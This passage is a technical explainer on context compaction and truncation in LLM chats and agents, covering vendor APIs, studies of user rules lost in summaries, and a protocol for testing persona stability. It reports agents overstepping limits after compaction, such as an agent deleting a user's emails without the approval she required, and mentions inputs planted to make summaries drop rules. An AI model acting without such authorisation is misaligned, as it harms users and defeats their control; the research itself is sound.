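1. The conversation reaches a trigger, typically a set number of tokens.
2. The program sends the history to a model, often the same one that is talking to the user, and asks for a summary.
3. The summary takes the place of the turns it covers. Some programs leave the latest turns out of the summary and keep them word for word.
4. The next request contains the system prompt, the summary, any turns kept word for word, and the user's new message.

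When the window fills up again, the program repeats the process, and the old summary becomes part of the text that the model summarises.

Coding agents usually summarize earlier turns when the window is 90% to 95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The default is 90% in Inspect, a model-testing program from the British government's AI Security Institute. The agent program OpenClaw keeps recent messages intact, so the model draws on both those messages and the summary in later turns.

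Unlike deletion, summarizing old turns requires an extra model call. *Compaction*, the documentation for a TanStack software library, lists both options. By default, the library deletes the old text and leaves a short marker in its place.

The extra call to summarize a long history can be expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history. At Claude Fable 5's prices, reading it would cost $8, and writing a 100,000-token summary would cost another $5 and take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore keep each summary for later requests instead of making a new one from the stored transcript every time.

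### Anthropic's and OpenAI's services

Anthropic offers two kinds of compaction, both in beta. Its *Compaction* page describes the automatic kind. When the input passes a threshold (150,000 tokens by default), Claude writes a summary, and the API puts it in a "compaction block" and continues the reply from there. On later requests, the API drops every message before that block. This doesn't remove the system prompt, because developers send it in a separate field.

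The default summary prompt instructs Claude to include anything that would help it continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't mention the user's rules or the assistant's tone. Developers can write their own prompt, but it replaces the default completely, so a prompt that contains only "Keep the user's rules" loses the request for the state of the work. The API can also pause after the summary so the program can put recent messages or instructions back before Claude continues.

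Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends the newer kind, compaction on demand, wherever it is available. The developer's program can request a summary at any point, and it puts the returned summary block at the start of the message list, replacing the messages the block covers. The program can keep the last few turns word for word, or let the conversation continue while Claude writes the summary. In a cookbook example, Anthropic replaces the whole history with the block.

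OpenAI also offers compaction, either when the context reaches a threshold or on request. The result is an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next request. Developers can't read this item to check for a particular rule, so they have to test how the model behaves after compaction.

OpenAI's standalone compaction endpoint returns a complete new window, which can include some items from the old one as well as the encrypted item. Developers should pass this window on unchanged. OpenAI's guide doesn't specify which old items are kept in their original form.

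Some settings don't depend on the summary. If a developer has changed the required output format during a conversation, OpenAI's automatic compaction restates the latest format right after the compacted item. It also preserves the definitions of tools added during the conversation. After on-request compaction, the developer has to supply both again. A rule in a user's message doesn't get this treatment, however important it is to the user.

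### How a summary differs from truncation

Under either truncation rule, a turn stops affecting the model directly once the software deletes it. With compaction, the deleted turn can still have some influence, but only through the summary that replaces it.

| Text | Sliding-window deletion | Fixed prefix | Compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | lost first | kept | kept if the program resends it with each request |
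| Rule in the user's first message | lost | lost sooner | kept only if every summary repeats it |
| Early facts and agreements | lost | lost sooner | kept if the summary includes them |
| Early replies in character | lost | lost sooner | a description at best |
| Mistaken early replies | lost | lost sooner | can survive as statements of fact |

If a summary replaces 50 replies in pirate speech with "the assistant speaks like a pirate", the model keeps the instruction but loses the examples it was imitating.

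If the model had already drifted into plain assistant talk, the summary may describe an ordinary assistant helping with a spreadsheet, and the next reply starts from that description. This may help explain why compaction didn't reliably reset drift in the long coding sessions described earlier.

Repeated compaction increases the risk of losing a rule. If a rule has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten. Once a summary omits the rule, later summaries can't restore it unless someone restates it or it appears in a file the model can read.

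### What agents do when a rule disappears

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after compaction. Each of nine tasks gave the agent a rule, a long stretch of harmless work, and finally a request that conflicted with the rule. For example, the rule might forbid emailing anyone outside the company, and the request might be to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Software checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect.

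Seven models did each task three times under seven conditions, which made 1,323 episodes. These are the four conditions most relevant here:

| What the agent had in its context | Share of episodes that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The history without any rule | 47% |
| The history with the rule | 0% |
| A summary of the history with the rule | 30% |
| The same kind of summary, plus the exact text of the rule | 0% |

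After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19% and GLM-5.1 in none.

To check whether the missing rule caused the violations, Chen had three judge models look for the rule in 81 summaries. By majority vote, 18 summaries contained the rule, and none of them led to a violation. Of the 63 without it, 40% led to a violation. In a larger set of 405 summaries, the violation rates were 0% with the rule and 38% without it. That set included some summaries of input with text deliberately planted to make the summary omit the rule.

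A further test with GLM-5.1 examined whether the violations came from losing the rule or from the length of the text. The model never broke the rule with a full history of 5,900 tokens. It broke it 60% of the time with a summary that omitted the rule, and putting the rule back into the same summary reduced the rate to zero. This is strong evidence that deletion caused the violations, although 5,900 tokens is too short to test how well a model follows a rule in a very long context.

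DeepSeek's model broke the rule in 59% of episodes after compaction, compared with 37% when it was never given the rule. Chen suggests that the summary made the forbidden action look like ordinary unfinished work. This may be right, but each figure comes from only 27 episodes, and the seven models taken together broke the rule less often after compaction than when they were never given it.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write in English. For safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, the increase was only 6 points, because models often refuse requests that would break these rules even without instructions. A persona's rules are mostly like the company-specific ones, since nothing in a model's training would make it keep talking like a pirate or avoid mentioning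 a competitor.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. Each figure in this table comes from 15 episodes with company-specific rules.

| Summary by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Violations depend on the summariser and, once the rule is gone, on the agent too, although Chen concludes that only the summariser matters. GLM's good record disappeared when it had to work from another model's summary. With DeepSeek's summaries, violations ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted.

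When Chen cut the length limit for summaries from 300 words to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Violations rose with more rounds of compaction, reaching 78% after four.

Chen's comparison includes close equivalents of the two truncation methods. Keeping only the latest text, as in sliding-window deletion, led to violations in 38% of episodes, compared with 26% for a summary. Also keeping the oldest turn, which is similar to keeping a fixed prefix, led to none, because that turn contained the rule. In AutoGen, a Microsoft library for building agents, a setting that keeps only the latest messages removed the rule every time, and DeepSeek's model then broke it in all 20 runs.

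A summary is therefore somewhat safer for a rule than sliding-window deletion, but much less safe than a fixed prefix that contains the rule. Chen found that compaction caused no violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved, but raised violations by 50 points when the same rule was in a user's standing instruction.

### Rules that users add

Users often give rules in the middle of a task. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls these side constraints and defines them as requirements or preferences that govern how the model does a task and stay in force for later turns. In "Email Sarah that I'll be late, but always show me drafts first", the side constraint is the request to see drafts first.

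In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails from the inbox of its owner, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang and colleagues began with this incident, citing Yue's post on X and a Business Insider article. They then tested whether compaction can cause this kind of failure, which would not establish that it caused Yue's.

An agent based on gpt-oss-120b had tools to list, read and delete emails. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. After 100,000 tokens, the software compacted the history, and a scripted user message such as "continue" followed. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

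The summary prompt, which OpenClaw also uses, has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences, but only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. Two of the 25 sessions with those summaries ended in unauthorised deletions, compared with 28 of the other 75.

Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Misleading summaries may be one reason deletions continued. One summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, and a repeated rule would have conflicted with that false goal without correcting it. The agent could also delete something at any point in the rest of the session, whereas Chen's agents made a single decision.

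For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules and put each into the first user message of 50 contexts, each about 100,000 tokens long. This gave 750 instances per compaction method in each of three settings: ordinary chat, tool use and long research tasks. On average, 17% of the rules survived compaction.

That average covers a wide range. Keeping only the five latest turns preserved none of the rules. In tests on 300 instances of about 220,000 tokens, GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98% of the rules, depending on the setting.

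The chat contexts were a harsh test because each joined about 128 separate conversations, and a summariser might reasonably treat a rule from the first as out of date by the last. This explains at most part of the loss, because the methods other than GPT-5.4-mini kept an average of only 5.4% of the rules in the 100,000-token research contexts, which were single, continuous sessions.

Summaries kept rules more often if the rules came late in the history, if the user repeated them, or if the history was short. At 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90% in the tool-use setting. Changing a rule's wording helped less. With one summariser, introducing a rule as "an important constraint" raised retention from 9% to 22%. Summaries were least likely to keep rules about how to reach an answer and usually most likely to keep preferences about the answer, but apart from GPT-5.4-mini, the best method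 kept only 36% of preferences.

Real constraints were lost as well as invented ones. The researchers collected 126 constraints that people had written in requests to fix software, along with the coding sessions that followed, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Keeping the five latest turns preserved 17.5%, because the agent had sometimes restated the constraint while working. A rule that keeps appearing in a model's replies has more chances to be kept, just as a persona's tone outlasts its rarely used rules.

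### Storing rules outside the summary

Wang and colleagues got much better results by keeping side constraints in a separate list instead of relying on the summariser to preserve them. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and adds any side constraint it finds to the list. The software then appends the list to every summary.

| Setting | Rules in the summary | Rules in the list | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the list added |
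|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

In the compliance test, the model chose between two responses, one of which followed the rule. Random guessing would score 50%, so the scores of about 54% suggest that the rules had almost no effect after an ordinary summary.

Asking the summariser to preserve user rules also helped, but retention in the chat setting stayed below 40%. Finding the rules is easier for a separate model that looks only for them than for a summariser that must also decide which parts of 100,000 tokens matter for the task.

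The list came after the summary and right before the test question, which is a favourable position. The experiments on reminders suggest that models follow text more reliably when it is near the latest message, so the same list might work slightly less well at the start of the prompt.

### Why task scores barely change

Although compaction loses many instructions, Salle and colleagues found that agents that use it mostly don't do poor work. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-5.3-Codex on three demanding sets of tasks: reproducing the results of research papers, rebuilding programs from their behaviour, and training small language models.

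The threshold that triggered compaction ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the GPT models compacted their context 15 to 28 times per run on average, and at the highest setting they did so no more than twice. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same across settings. On the research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction, scoring 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. Gemini compacted too rarely to show whether the threshold affected its scores.

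None of the four alternatives in the study clearly improved on an ordinary summary by the same model. One alternative saved the full history to a file that the agent could consult, so in principle nothing was lost. This made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 on the research papers, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell to about 0.24. The study ran few tasks, each twice per configuration, so it could have missed moderate differences.

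The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. These were in the first user message, so after compaction the agent had them only if the summary repeated them. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

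These results are consistent because the benchmarks score the software the agent produces. An agent that forgets which functions it has finished can check its files. But an instruction such as "don't use the internet" isn't in those files, and obeying it leaves no trace. If a later summary omits the instruction, the agent may break it and still produce software that is as good or better. A developer who judges compaction by task scores could therefore conclude that it is harmless.

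The three studies disagree more about how often rules disappear, but their conditions explain much of the difference.

| Study | Conditions | Rules still present after one compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | strict word limit on the summary | about 22% |
| Wang and colleagues | one short rule in 100,000 tokens or more, mostly smaller summarisers | 17% |
| Salle and colleagues | three rules in the opening task description, leading models | about 67% |

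The last study also suggests that the first summary is the most likely to drop rules. If every compaction removed a third of the remaining rules, fewer than 2% would be left after ten, but about a third remained. Copying a rule from a short summary is probably easier than picking it out of a long history. However, only the longer runs reached a tenth compaction, so the averages for the first and tenth compactions may not describe the same runs.

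### What no summary can avoid losing

Some loss is mathematically unavoidable. Tirmazi and colleagues compare compaction to a communication problem in which one person knows the whole history and can send a single message of limited length to another, who must then answer a question about the history that the sender didn't know in advance. They prove that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that does so.

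Known results about such messages therefore apply to summaries. Suppose a conversation has settled *n* independent yes-or-no questions, and the user may later ask about any one of them. For the chance of a wrong answer to be at most *ε* on every question, the summary needs at least

*n*(1 − *H*(*ε*)) bits, where *H*(*ε*) = −*ε* log₂ *ε* − (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*).

With 1,000 questions and a 10% error rate, this comes to about 531 bits. A token from GPT-3's vocabulary can carry at most 15.6 bits, so even a perfect code would need 35 tokens, and readable text would need far more.

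The limit grows with the amount of independent detail, so a summary of fixed length must eventually lose some of it. But the limit doesn't explain why a summary loses a persona. In Chen's experiment, a rule took up about 47 tokens, which fits easily into a summary of several hundred. The summariser left out the rule because it seemed less useful than something else.

The theory also distinguishes methods that select parts of the history, as both truncation rules do, from methods that write new text. In principle, a summary can do at least as well as any selection of the same length, since it could copy the selected text. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of question, a summary needs strictly less space than a selection.

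Real summarisers can fall far short of what is possible. The researchers gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only ask whether an item was on the list. The answers after compaction were close to random guesses, and a control experiment showed that the information was lost during compaction. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this purpose, made far fewer errors in the same space. Few chats need anything like this, so the test provides little evidence about personas, but it shows that telling a summariser what will matter later doesn't guarantee that the summary will include that information.

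### Copying rules into the fixed prefix

The safest arrangement combines a fixed prefix with a summary. The persona and standing rules go into the prefix word for word, and the summary covers facts, decisions and unfinished work. A request then contains, in this order:

1. the system prompt
2. the user's standing rules, in the user's own words
3. the summary
4. the latest turns
5. the new message

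With OpenAI's service, developers can put the rules in the instructions field, which they send with every request. With Anthropic's, they can put them at the end of the system prompt. Either way, the model still receives the rules if the provider's summary omits them.

Restoring the exact rules takes little space. At 47 tokens each, 20 rules would use 940 tokens, which would reduce the room for conversation in the earlier voice assistant example from 88 exchanges to 85. Chen also found that it didn't make agents less useful. With the exact rule restored after compaction, they completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing an address inside the company. Relevant rules still worked when mixed with 15 unrelated ones.

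Finding the rules takes more computation than storing them, because a model has to read every user message. Wang and colleagues' small model took at most 13 seconds for a 100,000-token context, or about 0.05 seconds per user message in the chat setting.

Updating the prefix also interrupts prompt caching, but the program can avoid most of the extra processing by waiting until the next compaction to add a rule. Until then, the user's message containing the rule is still in the window. Compaction changes the text after the prefix anyway, so adding the rule at the end of the prefix at that point takes almost no extra work. The program only has to save the rule before the summary replaces the message.

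If the program only adds to its list of the user's instructions, the list will eventually contain some that no longer apply. If the user asks for pirate talk on Monday and a formal tone on Tuesday, the program has to replace the first instruction. It also has to leave out requests that apply only once, such as "don't delete this email". Labelling the entries as the user's requests helps the model tell them apart from the developer's rules, which may take priority.

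Some habits can't go into the list word for word because nobody stated them. For example, the user and the model may have gradually settled into short, joking replies. Chen's method doesn't cover such cases. A program could write its own description, such as "The user likes brief, informal answers", and ask the user to confirm it, or it could keep two or three typical exchanges in the prefix as examples.

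## Testing whether a truncation rule keeps the persona stable

A developer can compare truncation rules by running the same long conversation under each one and measuring how often the model still follows its persona. The two-marker test only identifies which rule a system uses. Measuring how much the rule affects the persona also requires conversations with no truncation, because a persona can drift while its prompt is still in the window.

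### Five arms and a small window

Each arm (version of the experiment) uses the same model, persona, user messages and sampling settings. Only the treatment of old text differs.

| Arm | What the model receives after the first cut |
|---|---|
| No truncation | the whole conversation |
| Sliding-window deletion | only the latest messages |
| Fixed prefix | the system prompt and the latest exchanges |
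| Fixed prefix with reminders | the same, with a short restatement of the persona attached to the newest message |
| Compaction | the system prompt, a summary and the latest exchanges |

The tester's own program truncates the conversation at a limit far below the model's real one. Suppose the limit is 4,000 tokens including the reply, the system prompt has 500 tokens and each exchange has 200. Seventeen exchanges fit, but the 18th would bring the total to 4,100, so the program makes its first cut at that point. With a million-token limit, the first cut would come after about 5,000 exchanges.

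Under sliding-window deletion of whole messages and exchanges, the tester can predict when each piece of text will disappear:

- The system prompt goes at exchange 18.
- The user's first message goes at exchange 21.
- The last reply written with the prompt in place goes at exchange 37.

A run of 60 exchanges covers all three events. The untruncated arm reaches only 12,500 tokens by then, which current chat models can easily hold. With a fixed prefix, the user's first message is dropped at exchange 18. In the compaction arm, a 400-token summary and the latest five exchanges leave room for 10 more exchanges before the next summary.

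Four of the arms are identical until exchange 18, so they can branch from a single run of the first 17 exchanges. This saves computation and prevents the four arms from differing before the cut. The reminder arm has to run separately from the start. Its first cut still comes at exchange 18 if the program adds a 100-token reminder to each new message and removes it after the reply.

The small window holds few old replies for the model to imitate, so a tone may last longer in the real product than in the test. It also makes compaction look better than it is, because a summariser keeps a rule more easily when condensing 4,000 tokens than 100,000. The tester should therefore repeat the best two arms at the product's real limit.

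### Choosing what to measure

For a pirate persona, the tester could measure four things:

| Item | Where the model gets it | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the user "Captain" | system prompt | any ordinary question |
| Never recommends a dose of medicine | system prompt | "How much ibuprofen should I take?" |
| Gives weights in grams | user's first message | "How much flour do I need for a loaf?" |
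| Remembers a nut allergy | user's first message | "Which foods do I have to avoid?" |

Software can check all four by searching for particular words and units. The first two, "Captain" and the medicine rule, both come from the system prompt, but if the ordinary messages never mention medicine, the model can copy only "Captain" from its earlier replies. If "Captain" survives and the medicine rule doesn't, the model is probably copying those replies.

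The tester also needs a baseline, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did, to show how often the model would pass without any instructions. A model that declines to recommend doses in 40% of cases without being told to will still score 40% after truncation removes the instruction to decline.

A system-prompt rule that the model always follows can't reveal a difference between test conditions. Ding and colleagues first tested five output formats that their prompts emphasised three times, and the model passed all 900 checks. They then wrote nine harder formats, stated each requirement only once, and kept the four with pass rates between 30% and 90% in a pilot. For a truncation test, the pilot should compare answers with and without the system prompt, and the tester should drop any rule whose two pass rates are close.

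A few questions unrelated to the persona also help. Ding and colleagues asked 22 models questions such as "What is 7 times 8?" and, for 21 of them, found no difference between a real coding history and filler text. If a model failed such questions in one arm of the test, it would have a broader problem than persona drift.

### Asking the questions on a copy

As in the two-marker test, an answer left in the history can affect later results, so the tester should ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation.

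This takes only one extra request per test question. At exchange 18, for example, the program copies the text it is about to send and, in the copy, replaces the user's next message with the test question. It records the answer but saves neither the question nor the answer to the conversation, which then continues with the user's original message. If there are several test questions, the program makes a new copy for each one.

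The copy has to contain exactly what the model would have received at that point. A test question much longer than an ordinary message can trigger an extra cut. In the compaction arm, the copy should use the existing summary, since a new one might include different rules. The program should also save the full text of every request so the tester can confirm what the model received.

Test questions should prompt the model to show its persona rather than describe it. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms in 18-turn conversations. Between turns 6 and 18, the models' own questionnaire scores changed by at most 0.2 points on a 36-point scale, but other models' ratings of what they had written fell by 3.5 points for the persona with strong symptoms. So a model playing a pirate might still say it is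 one when asked, even if its ordinary replies no longer sound like a pirate's.

The wording around a question can affect the answer too. Ding and colleagues normally told the model to set the coding task aside before asking about its preferences. Without that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score after a real session rose from 0.66 to 0.92 out of 3. When the instruction was left out of both conditions, the gap between filler and the real session was still 1.18 points, so the wording hadn't caused the drift. Using the same wording in every arm keeps such effects out of the comparison.

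Some questions have no single correct answer, such as what a character worries about. For these, Luo and Laban compare the answer at turn *t* with the answer before the conversation began:

drift = 1 − cos(*E*(*A*₀), *E*(*A*ₜ)).

Here *E* converts an answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The measure rises with any change in the answers, including a reasonable response to something the user said. A rise in a truncated arm is therefore evidence about truncation only if it exceeds the rise in the untruncated arm.

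### Plotting the results

Each item has its own chart, with one line per arm. The vertical axis shows the share of conversations that passed, and the horizontal axis shows the distance in exchanges from the first cut, so exchange 17 is at −1 and exchange 37 is at +19. The untruncated arm has no cut, but its exchanges are plotted at the same positions as those in the other arms.

The questions should come just before and after each predicted event, with at least one early in the conversation. Two points before the cut are enough to show whether adherence was already falling. Averaging all four items into one score would hide the differences the test is meant to find.

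### When a model has to rate the replies

A text search can find the word "Captain", but it can't measure whether a reply sounds like a weary old pirate. Another model can judge this for thousands of replies, though less reliably when the difference is subtle.

*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a rater gave the higher score to the answer that fitted a persona. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 50%. As a rater, GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% when the other answer showed the opposite trait, such as low instead of high agreeableness, but only 78.9% when it showed a different trait, such as extraversion. Early drift probably looks more like the second case. Changing from a 5-point to a 7-point scale also noticeably changed some raters' results, so the scale has to stay the same throughout a test.

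The new method has the rater judge three things separately: how the reply approaches the task, how it treats the user and how it is worded. With a Qwen2.5 model, this raised the score on the harder test from 71.7% to 80.9%. The improvement looks much larger, from 36.5% to 68.2%, on a stricter measure that counts ties as failures, but raters who give whole numbers from 1 to 5 often produce ties, while the new method's continuous scores rarely do. The method also needs the rater's token probabilities, which some hosted models don't provide.

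Models' agreement with people varies between studies. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's ratings correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, almost as high as the 0.88 between the annotators. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the more basic task of identifying who was speaking in dialogue from novels, scripts and videos. People were right 90.8% of the time, and the models did worse.

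Combining several raters may add little to agreement with human ratings. In *PersonaArena* (2026), the ratings of a panel of models that debated them correlated with human ratings at 0.683, compared with 0.669 for Qwen3-32B alone. The choice of rater mattered far more, since DeepSeek-R1 alone reached only 0.330.

Ratings may also become less reliable later in a conversation, when they matter most for a truncation test. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used three model raters, whose agreement fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models' average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists (0.95), but that check used 20 single-reply narratives rather than long conversations. A tester should have people rate a sample of replies from every arm, before and after the cut, without knowing which arm each reply came from.

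### Why the replies have to be live

Giving every arm the stored replies from one good conversation as history saves compute, but it hides the effect of self-imitation. Under sliding-window deletion, the system prompt disappears at exchange 18, but the stored replies still contain "Captain" at exchange 40, so the model always has good examples to copy. In a live run, the model has to write the later replies without the prompt, and each lapse becomes part of the history.

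Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, measured how much a character's stored replies can affect a model's role-play. They took five real conversations of more than 20 turns and rewrote the character's replies to make them better or worse, without changing the user's messages or the plot. Four models then continued each version. Compared with the original history, the better one raised the models' average score by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse one lowered it by about 0.13.

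Mistakes in a model's history can also lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that on long tasks, raising the share of errors in a model's earlier turns lowered its accuracy at turn 100, even for larger models. Qwen3 models did not show this effect when they reasoned before answering, so the test should use the same reasoning setting as the product.

The user's messages, by contrast, can come from a fixed list, so that every arm of the test gets the same requests. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran each conversation twice, with the list in a different order each time, to keep the order from determining the result. But a real user might notice a lapse and ask the model to return to the pirate persona, and a fixed list leaves out such reactions.

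A model playing the user could react to replies, but it would introduce its own distortions. Zhu and colleagues asked a judge to tell such a model's messages from a real person's. Messages from a model with ordinary instructions passed as human only 18% of the time, when 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. Training a model on that person's chats raised the figure to 56%. A fixed list is simpler and fairer for comparing truncation rules, and the tester can check the chosen rule with real users afterwards.

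### How many conversations to run

Suppose the tester wants to detect a fall in adherence from 90% to 80%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real difference of this size. With one pass or fail per conversation, the number needed in each arm is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

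Here *p*₁ is 0.9, *p*₂ is 0.8 and *p̄* is their average, 0.85. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. The square roots are about 0.505 and 0.5, so *n* is about 1.41² / 0.01, or 199 conversations per arm.

Five arms of 199 conversations, each with 60 exchanges, would take about 60,000 replies, or 50,000 if four arms share their first 17 exchanges. Sharing also makes those arms easier to compare, because the tester can look at the difference within each conversation. In that case, 199 conversations per arm is probably more than necessary.

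Larger effects can be detected with far fewer conversations. The same formula gives about 14 per arm for detecting a fall from 90% to 40%, although it is only approximate for such small samples. A pilot with 20 conversations per arm should therefore reveal a lost system prompt before the tester runs the full experiment.

Very small samples can mislead, however. When Ding and colleagues used GPT-5 to rate Claude Haiku 4.5 on one answer to each of five questions per condition, the gap was −0.20, a slight drift in the opposite direction. With 25 times as many answers, the gap was 0.82.

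A tester can't reach 199 by counting 20 replies from each of 10 conversations. Replies in one conversation depend on each other, because a lapse in one makes a lapse in the next more likely and a bad summary affects every reply after it. If *m* replies from one conversation have an average correlation of *ρ*, they contain only as much information as

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent replies. With *m* = 20 and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 3, so the 200 replies are worth only about 30.

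The simplest solution is to choose one exchange in advance and compare the arms there. If the tester uses several exchanges from each conversation, they can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole conversations at random. The conversations must also differ from one another. Running the same messages 199 times at a temperature of zero could produce nearly identical conversations.

Comparing each of the four other arms with the untruncated one gives four chances of a false alarm. If the tester divides the 5% risk equally among the four comparisons, each arm needs 283 conversations instead of 199. The tester can stay with 199 by naming one main comparison before the experiment starts.

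### Signs, causes and next checks

| Sign in the results | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden drop when the system prompt leaves the window | the model no longer receives its instructions | restore the exact prompt on a copy and ask again |
| Gradual slope that starts before any cut | drift with the prompt still in place | compare with the untruncated arm at the same exchange |
| Delayed drop once the last in-character replies are gone | the model had been imitating those replies | on a copy from before the drop, replace the old replies with neutral text |
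| Repetitive loops | the model is copying its recent output, or a cut removed the record of a completed step | find out whether the repeated text is still in the window |
| Forgotten user facts with the persona intact | truncation removed early turns but kept the prefix | restore the message that contained the fact |
| Rules missing after a summary | the summary omitted them | read the summary, then add the exact rule on a copy |

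In each check, the tester changes one thing and asks the model the same question again. If restoring a piece of text doesn't restore the behaviour, losing that text probably didn't cause the change.

For the delayed drop, the neutral text should be as long as the replies it replaces. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using conversations that revealed a task gradually. They replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by an average of 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 when they repeated it to match the original length, so the shorter history didn't explain the improvement. They also replaced one reply at a time, and in more than half of the positions this made no difference to the final score, so a single lapse doesn't always affect what follows.

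Loops need particular care because their two causes call for opposite remedies. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when researchers put wrong answers to multiple-choice questions into the history, more than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of them. Removing the repeated text should help here. With agents, removing text can make repetition worse. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that in one experiment, agents repeated a failed tool call most often after the failed step had disappeared from their history.

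### A worked example with invented data

The following numbers are invented. They show the percentage of the 200 conversations in each arm that passed each item at exchanges 17, 18, 36 and 50, in that order.

| Arm | "Captain" | No doses | Grams | Nut allergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 96, 96, 91, 88 | 93, 93, 90, 89 | 95, 95, 92, 91 | 98, 98, 97, 96 |
| Sliding-window deletion | 96, 95, 84, 35 | 93, 41, 40, 39 | 95, 95, 28, 27 | 98, 98, 0, 0 |
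| Fixed prefix | 96, 96, 92, 90 | 93, 93, 91, 90 | 95, 29, 27, 28 | 98, 0, 0, 0 |
| Fixed prefix with reminders | 98, 98, 97, 97 | 97, 97, 96, 96 | 95, 28, 28, 27 | 98, 0, 0, 0 |
| Compaction | 96, 94, 91, 89 | 93, 92, 91, 90 | 95, 49, 38, 33 | 98, 93, 88, 84 |

Without any instructions, the same model passes the medicine question 40% of the time and the grams question 27% of the time. It never says "Captain" or mentions the allergy.

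In the untruncated arm, the "Captain" line falls from 99% at exchange 5 to 96% at exchange 17 and 88% at exchange 50. Truncation can't have caused this drift, so other arms that end near 88% show only the same ordinary drift.

Under sliding-window deletion, adherence to the medicine rule drops from 93% to 41% in a single exchange, almost the same rate as without instructions. When the tester restores the system prompt on copies of the conversation from exchange 18, adherence returns to 92%, so the missing prompt caused the drop.

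The model still uses "Captain" in 95% of replies after the prompt is dropped. The rate falls to 35% only once the last replies written under the prompt are gone too. When the tester takes copies of the conversation at exchange 18 and replaces the old replies with neutral text of the same length, the rate falls to 6%, which shows that the model had been imitating its earlier replies. A test that ended at exchange 30 and measured only the use of "Captain" would have made sliding-window deletion look safe.

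With a fixed prefix, results for both items from the system prompt stay close to those in the untruncated arm. At exchange 50, "Captain" is two points higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −4 to 8 points, so it's unclear which arm is better. The allergy and the grams rule disappear at exchange 18 because they were in the user's first message. Reminders don't help with either, since they repeat only the developer's instructions.

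Compaction usually preserves the allergy but not the grams rule. The tester searches the 200 summaries from exchange 18 and finds the rule in 64 of them. Conversations with summaries that include the rule pass about 95% of the time, while the others pass about 27%, the same as without instructions. The pass rate falls further after later summaries.

For this product, the developer would keep the fixed prefix and have the program copy the user's allergy and the rule about grams into it. Reminders raise the use of "Captain" by another 7 points at exchange 50 (confidence interval about 2 to 12), but they add 100 tokens to every request. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much the nautical tone matters to users.
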